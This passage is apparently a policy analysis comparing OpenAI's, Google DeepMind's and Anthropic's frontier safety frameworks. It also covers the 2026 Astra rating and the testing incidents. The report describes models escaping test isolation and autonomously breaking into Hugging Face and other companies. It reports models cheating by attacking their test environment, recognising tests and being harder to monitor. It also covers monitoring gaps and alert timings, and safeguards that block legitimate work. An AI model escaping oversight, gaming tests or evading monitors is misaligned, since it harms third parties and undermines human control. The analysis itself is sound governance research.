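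None of the revisions made the test easier for outsiders to apply. The February wording at least used a fixed historical period. The later versions depend on how fast Anthropic would progress without AI, which nobody can observe, and on internal records that few people can see.

Anthropic has acknowledged since version 3.0 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences, but it has not added any. A trigger at 1.5 times the normal pace would have left room for the errors METR found, much like the safety buffers in Anthropic's first policy. The company's private estimate had passed that level by August, three months before it declared the threshold met.

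## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra model

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general duty to pause, but OpenAI's written policy still includes one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the highest danger level until it has specified the protections such a model needs. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The company paused some of the work, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

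A few weeks before the August announcement, other OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Part of Astra's delay resulted from that accident, which makes it harder to tell how much the framework itself constrained OpenAI.

### Which risks OpenAI tracks

The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a model ability most closely when the risk it creates meets five criteria:

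- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale in the definition.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools available in, say, 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

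The last criterion limits the framework to harms that would be too late to correct after release, which excludes harms that people can still remedy as they build up. The framework also excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for, however serious.

OpenAI found that three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It studies a separate list of "research categories" but does not track them as closely. These include long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberately underperforming in tests, and undermining safeguards. Nuclear and radiological weapons are also on this list, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

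### The High and Critical levels

Each tracked area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering of a biological threat without human intervention |
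| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

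The Critical level for self-improvement is much higher than Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which requires a doubling of the pace of progress.

For a High model, OpenAI must have strong security during development and, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it at large scale inside the company. The framework explains that a model able to get round sandboxes (closed environments for running risky software) or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

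OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework does not list these safeguards, and it directs OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at this level, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

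This rule could be read as stopping all work on the model until OpenAI has written the new standard and met it. On a more lenient reading, OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards, which it could do quickly, and may then continue any work that meets them. The framework does not state how strong the safeguards must be or how confident OpenAI must be that they work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, found version 2 clearer and more sensible than its predecessor, but objected that without any stated level of assurance, the document "isn't much of a commitment".

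### Who measures and who decides

OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model before release. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools, but OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. If the automated results leave doubt, experts can investigate further, for example with laboratory studies.

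The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It reviews one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. The same executive appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. Outside evaluators and experts may contribute evidence but have no vote.

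The staffing behind this process came into dispute in August 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI may change its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed. It would also have to conclude that changing its requirements did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

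OpenAI can easily be more protective than a rival that has almost no safeguards, so most of the restraint comes from the condition on overall risk. That condition also loosens as rivals become more careless, which tends to happen with arguments from marginal risk. The duty to announce the change is more useful because it would at least let outsiders contest the reasoning.

Rivals can also affect a decision less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require a public announcement when this consideration decides the outcome. OpenAI did not invoke the clause on rivals in its announcement of the Astra rating.

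### Changes from the 2023 version

OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Version 2 removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no practical part in its work. It also split the model autonomy category. Self-improvement remained a tracked area, while long-range autonomy and self-replication became research categories.

OpenAI also changed how it judges safeguards. It used to repeat its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. A model trained to refuse would do badly on those tests, but a bad score did not show how easily a user could get past the refusals. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed and assesses how well each safeguard works. It gave less priority to safety drills, preferring to have red teams attack the safeguards continuously.

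The most contested change was the removal of persuasion. OpenAI argued that the risk did not fit its criteria and that much of the response had to come from society as a whole. It now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond too, but did not think this excused OpenAI. The 2023 version had described a Critical model as one persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model could plausibly do severe harm. Even if OpenAI had no good way to test for it, it could have placed persuasion in the research categories, which include other risks that it cannot yet measure well.

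### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards so that the tests would reveal their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the models planned and carried out the attack autonomously.

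OpenAI was not monitoring the test. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The monitoring did not cover every other use of models with tools.

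Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had warned in the framework about models that could escape a sandbox or evade monitoring. But the framework's safeguards against misbehaviour applied to "large-scale internal deployment", which does not clearly include testing. OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities added to the risk, because they involve giving a capable model an offensive task after removing most of its tendency to refuse. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the models were more dangerous in OpenAI's tests than they would have been when used by customers.

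Other developers had similar accidents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says every major AI lab has reported recent cyber incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and the Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their models.

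Rules that apply only at release would not have covered any of these incidents. A developer could have followed such rules and still harmed another company, because the harm came from testing whether a model was safe to release.

OpenAI wrote its framework to deal with hazards before they caused harm, but it found this gap only after an accident, so its response was largely corrective. It stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also strengthened isolation, extended monitoring and required better evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

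### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI's concern about Astra came from tests in early August, while the company was still repairing its research systems. The tests were separate from the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face. OpenAI afterwards halts some advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
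| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | OpenAI says its largest planned training run is still on hold, and promises to revise the framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
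| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI published the first finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a day after reaching it. As Anthropic had done with biological weapons in 2025, OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. It also said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

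The pause was partial from the start, and Astra work that met the new requirements could continue. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some portions of the work and would eventually release the model.

The two-week halt and the hold on the larger run both concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI said it used the two weeks to secure its training systems after the Hugging Face break-in. It held back the larger run, intended for future versions of Astra, until it had set stricter safety and security requirements for the training environment. Meanwhile, it ran smaller training experiments to see how the models behaved. On 18 August it still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold and was moving safety research to the more secure systems first.

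OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it confirmed the Critical rating. That order is consistent with the lenient reading of the framework. OpenAI had suspected that the model was Critical, written new requirements and decided that the run met them before it resumed work. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) based the rating on automated tests and on trials that experts supervised. Some of the automated results are weak evidence of Astra's abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but some of these flaws may have appeared in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given,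 then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In another internal test, on software resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one.

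The expert-led trials match the threshold's wording most closely. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary research tools, the source code of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and the goal of compromising each. The model could run up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research.

Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to turn ordinary user access to the operating system into full control. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

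Tests by an outside company, Irregular, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the framework does not define "many" or "hardened". OpenAI's trials covered a browser and an operating system, and Irregular may have used a stricter meaning of "fully hardened". A company that wanted to rate the model High could have used this ambiguity to justify doing so. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, which was reasonable because its tests probably underestimated what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

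### Biology and self-improvement

OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. In one of the biology tests, the result depended heavily on how OpenAI scored refusals. Astra answered 63% of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge correctly, below OpenAI's warning score of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, to avoid treating them as a lack of knowledge, the score rose to 90%. Astra scored above the warning level on three of the four tests for the High rating, although OpenAI thinks two of these may be too easy to remain useful.

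Astra did not reach the warning score on any of the four tests for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI had just replaced two older tests. On one of them, early versions of the model had worked out a hidden fact about the answers from the name of a setting in the test software. OpenAI calls the new warning scores preliminary, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

The self-improvement rating is more surprising. Astra solved 78% of 41 debugging problems that had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days, yet OpenAI placed it below the warning score for High. Debugging is only part of a research engineer's job, but it is the kind of help that the High level describes. However, OpenAI had little to gain from a lenient rating, because a High rating in self-improvement requires only strong security, which Astra already needed for other reasons.

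### How well the safeguards worked

OpenAI said the safeguards had to deal with both people using Astra for attacks and the model taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. It trained the model to refuse more reliably and added automated checks on requests, answers and the model's behaviour.

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that improvement may come from the choice of prompts. According to the system card, OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts created to defeat earlier models, so earlier models would be expected to do badly on them. Half of those prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise them.

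Attackers can also try repeatedly, and ten independent attempts with an 8.5% chance of success each would give a 59% chance of at least one success. These tests also leave out the other protections that OpenAI uses in its products. The refusal rate alone cannot show that the risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, so OpenAI's case depends on the combined layers of protection. Four outside companies attacked that combination and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own search for new techniques found some that elicited help with attacks, and it added protections against them.

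To test for unauthorised behaviour, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding system. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify how this test related to the model's training, and to stress that the absence of failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which weakens one of the layers of protection OpenAI relies on.

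OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it monitors, which covers running a model but not updating it during training. Constantin's phrase "a fifth of the machine" therefore overstates the added computing. If running the model took 60% of the computing in a training run, monitoring all of that would add about 12% to the total. OpenAI says the added computing varies widely between kinds of work.

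Inside the company, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is short compared with the 12 hours Astra had to find its way into an operating system, but long if a model doesn't first have to find a flaw it can use. This monitoring can limit the damage from a break-in, but OpenAI must still rely on isolation and the model's training to prevent the first harmful action.

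### Who could use what

OpenAI released Astra widely, but limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Approved defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a more cautious version of the model. OpenAI warned users that its checks might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some not directly related to cybersecurity.

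The restrictions burden defenders. A security team often needs to show that a flaw is exploitable before deciding how urgently to fix it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such requests with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. A small business outside the programme therefore gets almost none of this help, even if it has a good reason to ask. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it would block some legitimate work to find and fix weaknesses at a time of growing AI-assisted attacks.

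The same trade-off appears in biology on a smaller scale. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66% for Sol. But it also blocked almost 5% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

### The promised revision

On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and to reflect what future models could do. By early December it appeared not to have published a new version. Version 2, from April 2025, is the latest available, although OpenAI says it reviews the document at least once a year. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws. That document kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

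In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. The company aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, after learning that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

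These posts extend prevention to models still in training, but the framework still has no Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but released one under the old version. In its September announcement, OpenAI described in general terms what Astra's safeguards must achieve and gave some test results, but did not say what results would have prevented the release.

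### Whether the threshold held OpenAI back

The threshold did affect how OpenAI handled Astra. The company restricted work on the model before it had proof that the model was Critical, accepted the cost of extra monitoring and withheld some of the model's most valuable abilities from most customers. Axios wrote that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI could have used the threshold's vague wording, or Irregular's results, to justify a lower rating. However, a Critical rating also advertises a model's power, so OpenAI had something to gain from it.

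It is harder to say how long the threshold delayed Astra. The model came out 27 days after the first warning, but OpenAI had not announced a launch date to compare with the actual release. Some of the work might have stopped even without the threshold. OpenAI attributed the two-week training halt to its models' break-in at Hugging Face, which would have given any company strong reasons to secure its systems. The restrictions of 7 August are better evidence of the framework's influence, because OpenAI tied them to the possible Critical rating.

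The case is weaker evidence on whether the framework could stop a release. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, set the standard for the new safeguards and then judged that it had met that standard. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership approved the launch. Outside testers could have embarrassed the company by finding a serious weakness, but they could not have delayed the model. The UK's AI Security Institute examined how easily Astra could be monitored, but it had limited time and did not complete all of its planned tests. OpenAI has since agreed to let outside assessors work within the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

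The fast release could mean that OpenAI's framework worked, since its purpose is to make the company build protections in time. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it released its first model rated High in that area. But the company could also have quickly judged its safeguards sufficient because it set itself an easy test. Outsiders could have told which was the case if OpenAI had set a pass mark before the results came in and published it.

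The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* called commercial pressure the real test of the pause. OpenAI faced only a little of that pressure with Astra, because it was satisfied with the model's safeguards within four weeks. The test would be harder if a model's safeguards kept failing for months while rivals released their own models. Anthropic came closer to that situation with the delay it announced in November. In August, it had told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

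## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google may keep developing a model that has reached a dangerous level as long as it considers the model's weights secure enough. Most of the other conditions apply only when Google wants to release the model or use it internally for especially sensitive work. OpenAI's framework requires the company to stop developing a model at the highest danger level until it has specified suitable protections, but Google has no equivalent rule for its Gemini models.

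Google DeepMind, the division of Google that develops Gemini, lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.1 still appeared to be the latest in early December 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Introduces Critical Capability Levels |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Adds two levels for models that might undermine human control |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Adds a level for harmful manipulation and describes risk assessment in more detail |
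| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Adds Tracked Capability Levels, raises the recommended security against misuse, and sets acceptance rules for misalignment |

### Critical levels, tracked levels and alerts

A Critical Capability Level is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main routes Google can foresee. A model at this level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards.

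Tracked Capability Levels cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set two so far, one for weapons and one for models that might evade oversight. It promises a response proportionate to the lower level of harm, but doesn't explain how it distinguishes significant harm from severe harm.

A model that reaches an alert threshold may reach a critical level before Google's next full assessment. The safety buffer between the two should be larger when models improve faster. Suppose Google assesses its models every six months, scores on a cyber test rise by 10 points in that time, and the critical level corresponds to a score of 80. An alert at 70 is then just early enough. If scores start rising by 20 points every six months, Google must either lower the alert to 60 or test every three months, both of which the framework allows.

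When a model reaches an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually involves more safeguards. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include resetting the alert.

### From identifying a risk to accepting it

Google's process has five steps, which it repeats as appropriate before and after release.

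The framework begins with risk identification, in which Google looks for ways its models could do significant or severe harm, using its own lists of risks, its staff's expertise and outside research. It has identified four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; harmful manipulation; and a combined area covering AI research and misalignment.

The second step, inherent risk assessment, estimates how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Google does this before the first external deployment of each new frontier model and tries to give the model the tools and computing power that users might add. It may skip the full assessment for a release to a few trusted testers if it judges the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached one of the levels.

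An updated version of a model needs a new assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the earlier version. Google may also rely on its assessment of a more capable model. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* cites the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was less capable. This saves effort, but a model that is less capable overall could still be better at one dangerous task.

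Google accepts that outsiders may work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities in weapons and cyberattacks, so its tests in these areas have to be conservative. It doesn't expect anyone to work harder than Google at using Gemini for AI research, so in that area it may also use evidence of how much its models speed up its own work.

The third step is to apply safeguards. Security safeguards protect a model's weights against theft and tampering. Deployment safeguards, such as refusal training, monitoring and account bans, limit what people or the model itself can do once the model is in use. Google may wait until a model reaches a critical capability level before choosing the exact measures, because it cannot always predict which ones will suit future models.

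In the fourth step, Google assesses the residual risk. It considers how well the safeguards withstand testing, how likely people are to misuse the model, how many people will have access, and what has happened with similar models. If the model has reached a critical level, Google must also prepare a safety case.

In the last step, Google decides whether to accept the risk. If a model has reached none of the levels, Google automatically treats its risk as acceptable for further development and deployment. A model needs a safety case only if Google judges in the second step that it has reached a critical level, so a small difference in that assessment can decide whether one is required. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

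### The levels and their recommended security

Google recommends a security level for each critical level but not for the tracked levels. The security level numbers refer to RAND's scale of protection against model theft.

| Level | What the model can do | Security | Why Google does not ask for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, tracked | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified | |
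| Weapons, critical | Helps the same attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | The attackers who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the model |
| Cyber attack, critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft |
| Harmful manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Substantially and systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
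| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | None specified | |
| AI research acceleration, critical | Has been used to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 | The speed-up depends on whole systems and workflows, so the weights alone are less valuable to a thief |
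| AI research automation, critical | Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost | 4 | Google accepts substantial costs to innovation here, but says the whole field must adopt this level |

Google measures the added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. Rivals' models therefore don't affect whether Gemini reaches a capability level, but Google does consider them later when deciding which safeguards are enough.

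Google added Security Level 2+ to RAND's scale. It builds on SL2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, inspection of training data for tampering, and round-the-clock incident response. For all these levels, Google adopts RAND's security goals but not its list of specific measures.

Google's reason for stopping at security level 2+ for weapons is incomplete. Small groups with little money may be unable to steal a model, but they would not need to if a more skilled thief published or sold the weights. Google says a leak of such a model could be highly damaging. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, yet recommends a level designed mainly to stop other attackers. Its argument relies on defenders adapting before a thief can do severe damage.

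The acceleration level also comes late for a preventive measure, because a model reaches it only after helping to speed up AI progress. Unless Google acts on the earlier alert, it could be strengthening security when the model is already worth stealing. Google gives no figure for a substantial acceleration, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires the pace of AI progress to double.

### What Google must do before development, internal use and release

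Once a model reaches a level, the conditions depend on the danger and on what Google wants to do with the model.

| Planned use | Weapons, cyber attack or manipulation | AI research or stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Further development | Adequate security | Adequate security |
| Ordinary internal use | Adequate security | Adequate security |
| High-risk internal use | Adequate security | Adequate security and acceptable residual risk |
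| External deployment | Adequate security and acceptable residual risk | Adequate security and acceptable residual risk |

High-risk internal use means work that could make a severe threat possible, such as having a model build Google's security systems or automate AI research. Google includes it in the right-hand column because a misaligned model could do harm even if it is used only inside the company. For weapons and cyber attacks, the main concern is misuse by outsiders, and Google considers background checks and access limits sufficient to prevent misuse by its own staff. Anthropic's discovery that it had left thousands of contractors without its weapons safeguards shows why a company needs to keep checking that assumption.

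The division between insiders and outsiders also leaves out some accidents. In 2026, Gemini models broke into real companies' systems during testing, without a malicious user. A cyber test is neither an external deployment nor one of Google's two examples of high-risk internal use. Google could read the definition broadly enough to include such tests, but is not required to.

Further development depends only on security, so Google could keep training a model even if its deployment safeguards failed. If security were inadequate, the model would not meet the conditions for further development, but Google doesn't say what it would do then. It has no explicit duty to halt training, delete the weights or tell anyone. The strongest argument for this arrangement is that developers may need to keep working on a model to make it safe, though it also permits work that makes the model more dangerous.

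Google DeepMind has several times changed its rules for models that might evade human control. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* set two critical levels for misalignment, one where the danger first appears and another where automated monitoring is no longer enough. Version 3.0 described these levels as exploratory and attached no acceptance rules to them. Version 3.1 has acceptance rules but makes stealth and situational awareness a tracked level.

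Google must periodically assess the risks of a model at that level and add safeguards if it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable. It doesn't have to write a safety case, as it would at a critical level. It may also accept the model without further deployment safeguards if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would lead to harm. Those tendencies are reasonable to consider, but hard to verify in a model that has become good at hiding what it does. The placement below the critical level is also odd, because significantly undermining human control sounds severe.

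### When rival models are as dangerous

Google may accept more risk from a model that could enable misuse if other public models offer the same abilities with few safeguards, because it reasons that releasing its own model is then unlikely to add much danger. This comparison is one of several factors in its decisions about deployment safeguards. It can be decisive for security, because Google may depart from its recommended security level if its protection matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models.

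An example shows the logic and the weakness of the deployment rule. Suppose 100 people a year seek dangerous help from AI, and a rival's model gives it to 50 of them. Google's model has better safeguards and would help one in ten. If the two models' refusals are independent, releasing Google's model adds five successes, from the 50 people the rival's model refused. If the rival then improves its safeguards so that its model helps only five people, Google's unchanged model adds about ten successes.

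Google therefore needs to revisit its decision when its rivals improve. The framework says Google may update a risk assessment after release but sets no schedule for checking rivals' safeguards. Google could still tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it could not undo a theft that resulted from matching a careless rival's security.

OpenAI's clause on rivals requires OpenAI to announce publicly when it changes its requirements. Google's rules don't require such an announcement, so outsiders might never learn that a comparison had decided the outcome. Google can also treat the security condition as met if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. This exception applies even at its most demanding level, research automation, although the residual risk would still have to be acceptable for an external release.

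Google gives a related reason for not acting alone. It says its recommended security levels will have "limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. Suppose Google and four other developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20% chance a year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 67%. If Google alone reduces its risk to 2%, that chance falls only to 60%. If all five do so, it falls to about 10%.

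On those assumptions Google is mostly right, but acting alone still prevents some thefts. Google's argument is much weaker if its model is more capable than the others, because a thief could not get the same abilities elsewhere. Its claim about the industry is a good case for common rules, though it gives a leading developer little reason to wait for them.

### Alerts since Gemini 2.5

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 gave outsiders an early reason to doubt how openly the company would report its tests. Google released the model without the usual model card, a short document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and would publish the card, but it still had not appeared a week later.

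When the card came out, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston called it meagre. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once for each model family. Fortune reported that Bankston worried Google might then stop publishing separate results for specialised coding or cybersecurity versions, which can behave very differently from the original model.

Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber attack but no critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from August 2025, also reported an alert for weapons. Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold that November. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in February 2026, according to the extract from its model card on ConductAtlas, a website that analyses AI companies' documents. Google again found that the model did not give attackers enough help to reach the critical level.

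Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, gives results under version 3.1 of the framework:

| Area | Google's finding | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Modest help compared with searching the web; some experts got accurate, usable information for every stage of two attack scenarios | Alert only |
| Cyber attack | Reaches the alert threshold | Alert only |
| Manipulation | Some influence on people's beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversations | None |
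| Stealth and situational awareness | Correctly recognises that it is being tested but cannot get round the restrictions | None |
| AI research | Completes single coding tasks but cannot link them into a full research project unaided | None |

An alert is supposed to mean that a model may soon reach the critical level. Gemini models had been reaching the cyber alert for more than a year, but Google had not found that any of them had crossed the critical level. Some false alarms are reasonable for the sake of a safety buffer, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before models reach critical levels. But when almost every leading Gemini model reaches the alert, it no longer helps outsiders judge how close the latest model is to the critical level.

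In the weapons domain, Google ruled out the tracked level for Gemini 3.7 Flash "with reasonable confidence", even though the model had reached the alert for the higher, critical level. A model close to helping with severe attacks should normally be able to help with lesser ones already. Google may have made the alert much more cautious than its description suggests, or used different scenarios for the two levels. Either way, the model reached the alert first, so the tracked level gave no earlier warning.

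Google placed the model below the critical level partly because experts had to steer it explicitly to get some of the details. The need for expert steering matters because the threshold concerns attackers who may not know what to ask, but it would matter less if an expert published the prompts. The stealth result of "not reached" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the model could tell that it was being tested.

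Readers have limited means of checking Google DeepMind's judgements about risk. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* describes how the company estimates the harm that could follow if a model helped a particular kind of attacker, and calls the estimates highly uncertain. For cyber attacks, the company focused on how far an AI system built around the model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a June 2026 review of this report and similar documents from other companies, argues that readers should be able to follow each step from a test result to the remaining risk. Where a step is missing, they have to rely on the company's judgement.

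### Gemini 4 Argon

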